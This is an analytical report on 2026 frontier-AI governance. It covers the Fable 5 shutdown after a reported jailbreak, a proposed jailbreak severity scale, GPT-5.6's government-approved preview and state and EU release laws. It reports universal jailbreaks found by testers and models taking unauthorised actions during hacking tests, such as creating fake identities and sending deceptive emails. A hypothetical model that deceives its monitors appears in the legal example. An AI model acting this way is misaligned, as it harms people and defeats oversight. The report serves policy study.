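Anthropic's defence also depends on the Amazon report being the government's main evidence. On 12 June the company had received only a verbal account from officials, and said it believed the report it had reviewed was the basis for the order. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. If they used different techniques, Anthropic's comparison does not cover them.

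The exploit is awkward for Anthropic. In its 12 June statement, the company mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In its 30 June account, it added the exploit but still called the work routine defence, even though its rules for Fable 5 list exploit writing among the high-risk tasks that the filter should block. By that standard the filter failed, although a much weaker model could do the same task.

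Officials also gave a reason that had little to do with the jailbreak. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. If that was the main aim, improving a filter would not have met it. That aim would also explain why officials singled out Anthropic, since they believed no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

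Much of the evidence has not been made public. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, but the letter did not describe the threat in detail. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

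In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated the model, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. Kessler told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He referred questions about the analysis to the part of the department that includes CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models.

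### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The amount of detail matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

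The improvement made the model less useful to programmers, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. This tradeoff is hard to justify if the blocked technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from Haiku 4.5. It makes more sense as a condition of restoring access to the rest of the model.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Yet the government had shut Fable 5 down over concerns about the old safeguards. CAISI may have judged the safeguards as a whole while other officials worried about one gap, but outsiders cannot tell without a published report.

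Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and let the government test the repairs.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for government tests.
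- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

None of these commitments involves checking nationality. Foreign users also regained access when Fable 5 returned, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the original concern about those users.

Anthropic had never disputed that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary review in the executive order of 2 June, so developers will probably not treat the review as entirely voluntary.

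### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The companies and the government had argued over the jailbreak without an agreed way to rate its severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

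An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The table applies the scale to two invented cases. In the minor one, a user rewords a blocked request and the model points out a flaw in a shop's website that any free scanner would find. In the severe one, somebody posts a prompt online that makes the model do almost any hacking task at expert level on the first try.

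| Criterion | What raises the score | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking attackers further beyond their existing tools | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Working on more kinds of target and attack | Not needed | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needing less skill and effort to produce an attack | Not needed | Highest score |
| Discoverability | Being public or easy to find | Not needed | Highest score |
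| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Assessors can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. If they couldn't raise it, a narrow, secret technique that worked only once could be rated low even if it revealed a critical flaw in widely used software that put millions of computers at risk.

A jailbreak's level also depends on when someone assesses it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software, before it became public in December 2021 would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, stresses this moving baseline. The baseline is sensible for deciding which report to handle first, but it shares a weakness with the marginal-risk argument for open weights. As public models improve, the same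 dangerous help can get a lower score although it does as much damage as before.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would count as CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything described in the report. The government would probably have disputed Anthropic's assessment of the capability gain, so the scale alone would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic's proposal also sets no level that would justify taking a model off the market.

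Security specialists have criticised the scale by comparing it with CVSS, the system that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations relied too heavily on CVSS scores, which do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, because its four criteria do not cover where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

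Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies behind the scale would be rating their own products, and would prefer that an industry body ran it, such as the software security non-profit OWASP. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale but warn that labs have reason to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected lab and allow publication once the labs have had time to fix the problem. CERT/CC, a centre at a US research institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

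An independent grader would also have helped the government, which had to choose between a warning from one company and a denial from another. If reporting a small jailbreak can make everyone lose access to a model, labs may also become less willing to let outside researchers look for jailbreaks.

### What the shutdown cost, and how customers prepared for another

Anthropic said the order had recalled a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Most of them had used it for no more than three days, which limited the damage, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A shutdown a year later would have affected many more finished products. Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown also added uncertainty to Anthropic's plan to sell shares.

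Businesses lost access even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that sales tools, coding tools and automated agents might call Fable 5 without their users knowing, especially if a product switched automatically to the newest model. It advised companies to find every such connection, reroute it and record when they stopped using the model and what replaced it. Switching to a replacement could also create compliance work. A bank that had validated Fable 5 for checking documents, for example, might have to repeat the validation for Opus 4.8.

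Gartner told companies to rank the affected processes by how critical they were, how independently the AI worked, how easily people could reverse its actions and how much each process depended on Fable 5. It said they should then separate the processes that another model could handle from those that needed Fable 5's full ability. If Opus 4.8 could do 900 of a firm's 1,000 daily tasks, the firm could reroute those within hours, but it would have to assign the other 100 to people or delay them.

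Forrester's *Total Recall* recommended software that can switch between suppliers, a list of every workflow tied to one named model, and fallback models tested in advance. The choice of fallback determines which restrictions a company can work through. Opus 4.8 would have been enough in June, but not if the government had restricted all of Anthropic's models. A model from OpenAI would cover that case, though the same government could restrict it too. An open-weight model on the company's own servers would keep running under either order, but it would usually give weaker results and require more work from the company's staff.

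Foreign customers had the most reason to worry about relying on American suppliers. Anthropic already barred users in China, so the order mainly cut off people in allied countries and foreign nationals in the United States. The distillation campaigns had shown that the bar on China had large gaps, but cutting off British hospitals did nothing to close them. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

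In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis rejected the claim that Washington had deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. The evidence supports him, because the order also stopped Americans from using the model and officials gave a security reason. But a customer in Paris loses the model even if nobody meant to target France. Forrester cautioned that replacing an American model with a European or Chinese one can exchange one government's control for another's, and that a country also needs its own computing infrastructure and energy to be independent.

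## GPT-5.6: customers approved by the US government

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies that the US government had approved. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July. The limit covered all three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the cheapest).

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request to OpenAI was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. It came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

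OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. The reason for holding back Terra is less obvious, since OpenAI described it as about as good as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. However, all three models did better on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason.

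### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI had been showing the models to the government for about a month. It knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

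The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that even after an agreement with senior officials, Altman got a call from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 less than two weeks earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

OpenAI said it complied because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. In the same announcement, it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. A short delay harmed OpenAI little compared with a shutdown like Anthropic's, but a permanent system of customer approval could slow every later launch. OpenAI probably had other reasons for complying besides fear of a shutdown, because Axios'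 source said it had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable 5 went offline.

On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement in his memo that the government decided which customers could join the preview.

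### What testers found before the general release

During the preview, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the centre's questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the government's tests improved the product.

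OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives more detail about the company's other tests. Four private testing organisations had access from 3 June. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With safeguards on, the model at first completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when OpenAI used the best jailbreak from this search. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none of the tasks with that jailbreak, but this result covers only one attack.

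The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The institute had an advantage over real attackers because it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each request. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

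Public evidence suggests these jailbreaks were broader than the one that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, yet GPT-5.6 went on sale two days after the reported green light. The difference may be justified, because OpenAI had a chance to respond before launch, while Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards of a model already on sale. But without a published standard, a developer can't tell how serious a jailbreak has to be before officials object.

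The safeguards also inconvenienced legitimate users. OpenAI estimated that Sol's safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its previous models, and acknowledged that they could interfere with harmless work. ChatGPT and Codex users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### The executive order, step by step

President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June to create a regular process for such reviews. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the process, so it did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to launch. The table compares the planned process with what happened to GPT-5.6.

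| Step | Under the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability | CAISI tested the models under existing arrangements |
| Designation | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a covered frontier model | Officials acted before the designation process was ready |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | About a month of previews |
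| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | About 20 companies, each with government approval |
| General release | No date or deadline | 13 days after the preview began |

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The answer depends only on the model's hacking ability, even though OpenAI also rated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will be covered, because the criteria are classified.

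The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have it before the public does, so a developer that followed every step could keep the public waiting for much longer than a month.

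Even a 30-day review is long by the industry's standards. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, so 30 days would be more than a third of the time between versions. The delay can be shorter than the review if the review overlaps with the company's own testing, as it did for GPT-5.6.

The trusted partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under a separate part of the order, officials are to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. These organisations have fewer security staff than the large companies that usually receive new models first.

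Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. However, a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department relied on such powers when it imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days later. Another clause prevents companies from suing on the basis of the order. If officials took 45 days instead of 30, a developer could stop cooperating but could not ask a court to enforce the limit under the order.

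### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI was testing models well before the order. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the government renegotiated the two older ones (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

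By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements allow classified testing, and developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. These versions let testers estimate what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak. Testing only the public version could make a dangerous model look safe because its filters happened to work during the test.

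Under the order, the NSA, not CAISI, decides which models are covered. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers, but it is an intelligence agency, and much of its work is secret. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argued that the job belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

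### A framework that only some companies have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. Accounts differ on how many companies attended the meeting. Nolan's source described only a handful, while 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, counted more than ten.

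Most public information about the framework comes from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and several officials would share responsibility for the decision.

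Nolan reads one leaked term as limiting how a company's own staff can use a model under review. Most proposals for regulating releases don't cover internal use. Such use carries real risk, since OpenAI had recently traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to agents that were testing an unreleased model. But the limit would burden labs that use their newest models for research.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that the system relies on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. US officials can't delay a foreign lab's release just by requesting it, but leaving out open-weight models means that an attacker may be able to download one with skills similar to those that officials are reviewing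 in an American model.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and in November both Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models. The order does not require anyone to announce that a model is covered or how long officials had it, so buyers have to rely on leaks and voluntary company disclosures. The public record therefore doesn't show how officials have applied the framework to these later releases.

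### What government review can add

The argument for review has two main premises. The first is that the state knows about threats that labs do not. For example, an intelligence agency may know which industrial control system a hostile state is trying to break into, and can test whether a new model would help it do so. The second is that early access gives defenders time to prepare. If both are true, a short delay can prevent harm that the developer could not prevent alone.

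The first premise is plausible. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), although he has reason to be polite because his company needs the government's goodwill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous level of capability is a better basis for review than the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI.

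The second premise is weaker for a delay as short as GPT-5.6's. Thirteen days is enough to find flaws and decide which systems to protect first, but often not enough to fix the flaws, as the backlog from Mythos Preview showed. A longer head start would help defenders more, but it would also keep the model from others who need it, including defenders who weren't selected.

Even if both premises hold, they justify only testing models and giving defenders early access. To justify approving customers individually, officials would also have to know something about a customer that the lab doesn't. They may sometimes, as with the South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of ties to China. But officials could deal with such cases if they had the power to veto risky customers, without making every customer wait for approval.

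### How much needs to be secret

The White House declined to comment on its decision not to publish the framework, but secrecy has some clear advantages. Publishing the threshold could show hostile states which hacking skills worry the United States most and where its defences might fail. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. And if the test questions became public, a good score might only show that a model had been trained on them.

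These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, and perhaps the threshold too. They don't explain why officials would hide how long a review can take, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. The order classifies only the benchmarking process.

In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

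Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it. The paper proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is covered. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the government.

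### Whether the voluntary scheme is a licence

A licensing system normally requires a company to get permission and lets the government punish it for going ahead without it. The order contains neither element, but critics argue that both exist in practice, because officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers and export controls had just forced a rival's product off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls those controls an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model.

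Some people on the right agree with this left-leaning think tank on this point. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval system and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said companies have no room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk.

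The White House replies that testing is voluntary and releases are up to the companies. And the government shut down Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, not because Anthropic had skipped a review, since the review framework did not yet exist. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later warned that his bureau could act if companies ignored the review. The critics are therefore right about models as capable as Mythos, because a company can legally decline the review but has good reason to fear the result.

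Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose a mandatory permit without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one. A voluntary arrangement is harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest. Companies can sue over an export control, but few will want to provoke one to test the law.

Many of the critics would let the government keep its power over dangerous models. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block high-risk releases, while Google prefers an independent body with industry support and federal oversight. A formal licence would at least give a company published criteria and a decision it could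 appeal.

### Large firms and favoured customers

Secret rules can favor companies that have read them. A lab that knows what officials will test can design its safeguards and launch schedule around the review, while a smaller rival may have to guess or hire people with security clearances to find out. Smaller and open-weight developers also told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer closed models seen as "government-approved".

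The framework's scope limits part of this advantage. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August account of the framework's contents, reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, which would spare them the delay. A small lab that is catching up with the leaders has a more serious problem, because it won't know when it has become advanced enough to need a review. Companies that stay out may also be at a disadvantage in government contracts or in the choice of trusted partners, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

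Approving customers by name creates a different risk. Early access to a strong model is valuable, and officials who can grant or refuse it without published criteria can reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

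These are hypothetical cases, and the Center offers no evidence that politics influenced the choice of GPT-5.6's first users. Labs can also be unfair in choosing customers, and security firms complained of favouritism when Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview. But a customer that one lab rejects can try another, whereas a government can exclude it from every lab in the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A power company could then cite the criteria if officials rejected it and approved a similar competitor, but it would still need a written reason and someone to appeal to.

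### Whether other governments may test American models

Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, so the US government's involvement did not exclude every foreign tester. The order does not prohibit such testing, but it gives the US government access before any "other trusted partners", and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify as partners under the framework. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

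The argument for Washington to limit foreign testing is that every additional tester could leak information about a model's weaknesses, and a foreign agency might also use what it learned against American systems. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving access only to testers from close allies, such as the British institute.

The best argument on the other side is that a second government can find problems that the first one missed or had no reason to report. The British testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then worked to fix, which also protected American users. In July, after the release, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, according to Nolan. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails.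 The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so such testing needs strict controls.

Allies have their own interest in testing, because the models run in their hospitals and banks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the exclusive American preview as part of a broader shift towards treating access to AI as a national security matter. Ropes & Gray points out that if developers outside the United States submit a model to an American intelligence agency, they could raise security concerns in their own countries. A French company might reasonably refuse to show the NSA an unreleased model, and French officials could cite the same concerns for not relying on the NSA's judgement of an American one.

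## Release duties in EU, California and New York law

The US review framework that companies have to work with is unpublished, but three public laws cover the same releases. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to the most powerful models, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The laws require developers to assess serious risks, publish or file certain documents and report dangerous incidents, but none requires them to get permission before a release.

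### What each law requires

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The provider must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found and protect the weights.

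The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for these reports. It also requires signatories to send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office by the day of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

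California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reserves the fullest duties for "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying property worth over $1 billion, in one incident.

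New York copied most of California's SB 53. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State (2025) reported that she opened negotiations by proposing a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table uses the amendment's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

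| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Before release | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction | Public safety framework | Public safety framework, disclosure statement, fee |
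| At release | Safety report to the AI Office, information for business customers, public summary of training data | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Incident deadlines | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
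| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not its duties for general-purpose models. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties.

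The two state laws differ more than the table shows. California protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, even if the model involved is too small to count as a frontier model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final version has no such protection and no outside audits. But New York set up an office, paid for by the large developers, to enforce its law and gave it the power to write further rules. Developers have to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they operate a frontier model in the state. The law gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so this requirement falls short of a licence.

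California and New York exclude from their definitions of catastrophic risk any information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model. A lab therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. Anthropic made that argument as its main defence when the government shut down Fable 5.

### One release under three laws

Suppose Juniper, an imaginary San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the EU code and published a safety framework. It plans a preview for 20 American companies, then a worldwide launch.

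| Date | Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | Juniper approves the training run | Notice due by 16 November | Nothing new | Law not yet in effect |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | Nothing new | Nothing new | Disclosure statement must be on file |
| 1 February | American preview begins | Nothing due at this point | Transparency report due | Transparency report due |
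| 1 March | Worldwide launch | Safety report, customer information and training summary due | New report only if the model has changed substantially | Same as California |
| 10 March, 9 a.m. | Staff discover that the model has deceived its monitors outside a test, raising catastrophic risk | Probably no fixed deadline, since nobody was harmed | Report due by 25 March | Report due by 9 a.m. on 13 March |
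| 20 March | Juniper discovers that thieves have copied the weights, but nobody is hurt | Report due by 25 March | No report due | No report due |

Juniper can use the same risk assessments under all three laws, and California and New York both accept a system card as the transparency report if it covers the required points. The laws differ on what counts as a release. In both states, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets an outsider use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Juniper can therefore send the model to a testing company without publishing anything, but a preview like Project Glasswing, in which partners use the model in their work, requires a report. The EU's launch duties begin when a provider first supplies the model in the EU.

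The last two rows show a larger gap. Neither state requires a report of stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury, although a thief could sell copies for months before anyone is hurt. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have been reportable under the state definitions either, because it caused no known harm. The EU code covers the theft of weights but is less clear about a model that deceives its developer.

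If Juniper had trained the same model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, its EU duties would be the same, but almost nothing in the two state columns would apply. Some real models appear to be in that position.

### Most of a year's Claude models fall below the line

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The state laws also count that stage, so Anthropic probably owed no transparency report for those models. It published system cards anyway, but another company in the same position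 could legally publish nothing.

Anthropic did not say which models exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Mythos and Fable did, in which case the laws still cover the releases that worried people most. But the threshold is becoming a less reliable marker of capable models. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be "much bigger", according to a passage that Willison quoted. Most of those later models evidently improved a lot without passing 10²⁶.

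The reason is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computing, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

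These rates are uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites estimates that the computing needed for training halves every six to eight months, but argues that these estimates are misleading. If it halves every eight months, a result that took 10²⁶ operations last year takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ today and will reach the EU threshold about 27 months after it was first achieved. The slower rate gives lawmakers an extra year, but models as capable as those once covered would still fall below a fixed threshold.

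Lawmakers chose computing power as the measure because a company can plan and count it before training begins. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. Computing power is a simple measure that developers can apply in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, previously guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and now thinks that several used less than a third of that.

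The state laws count every operation equally, although chips can do many more low-precision operations than high-precision ones in the same time. They also don't specify whether a small model's total includes the computing used to train a large model whose answers it learned from. A lab could keep a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for internal use and sell a distilled copy that took 4 × 10²⁵. This is harder in Europe because the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret it, include computing spent on generating training data.

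### What Kaplan would measure instead

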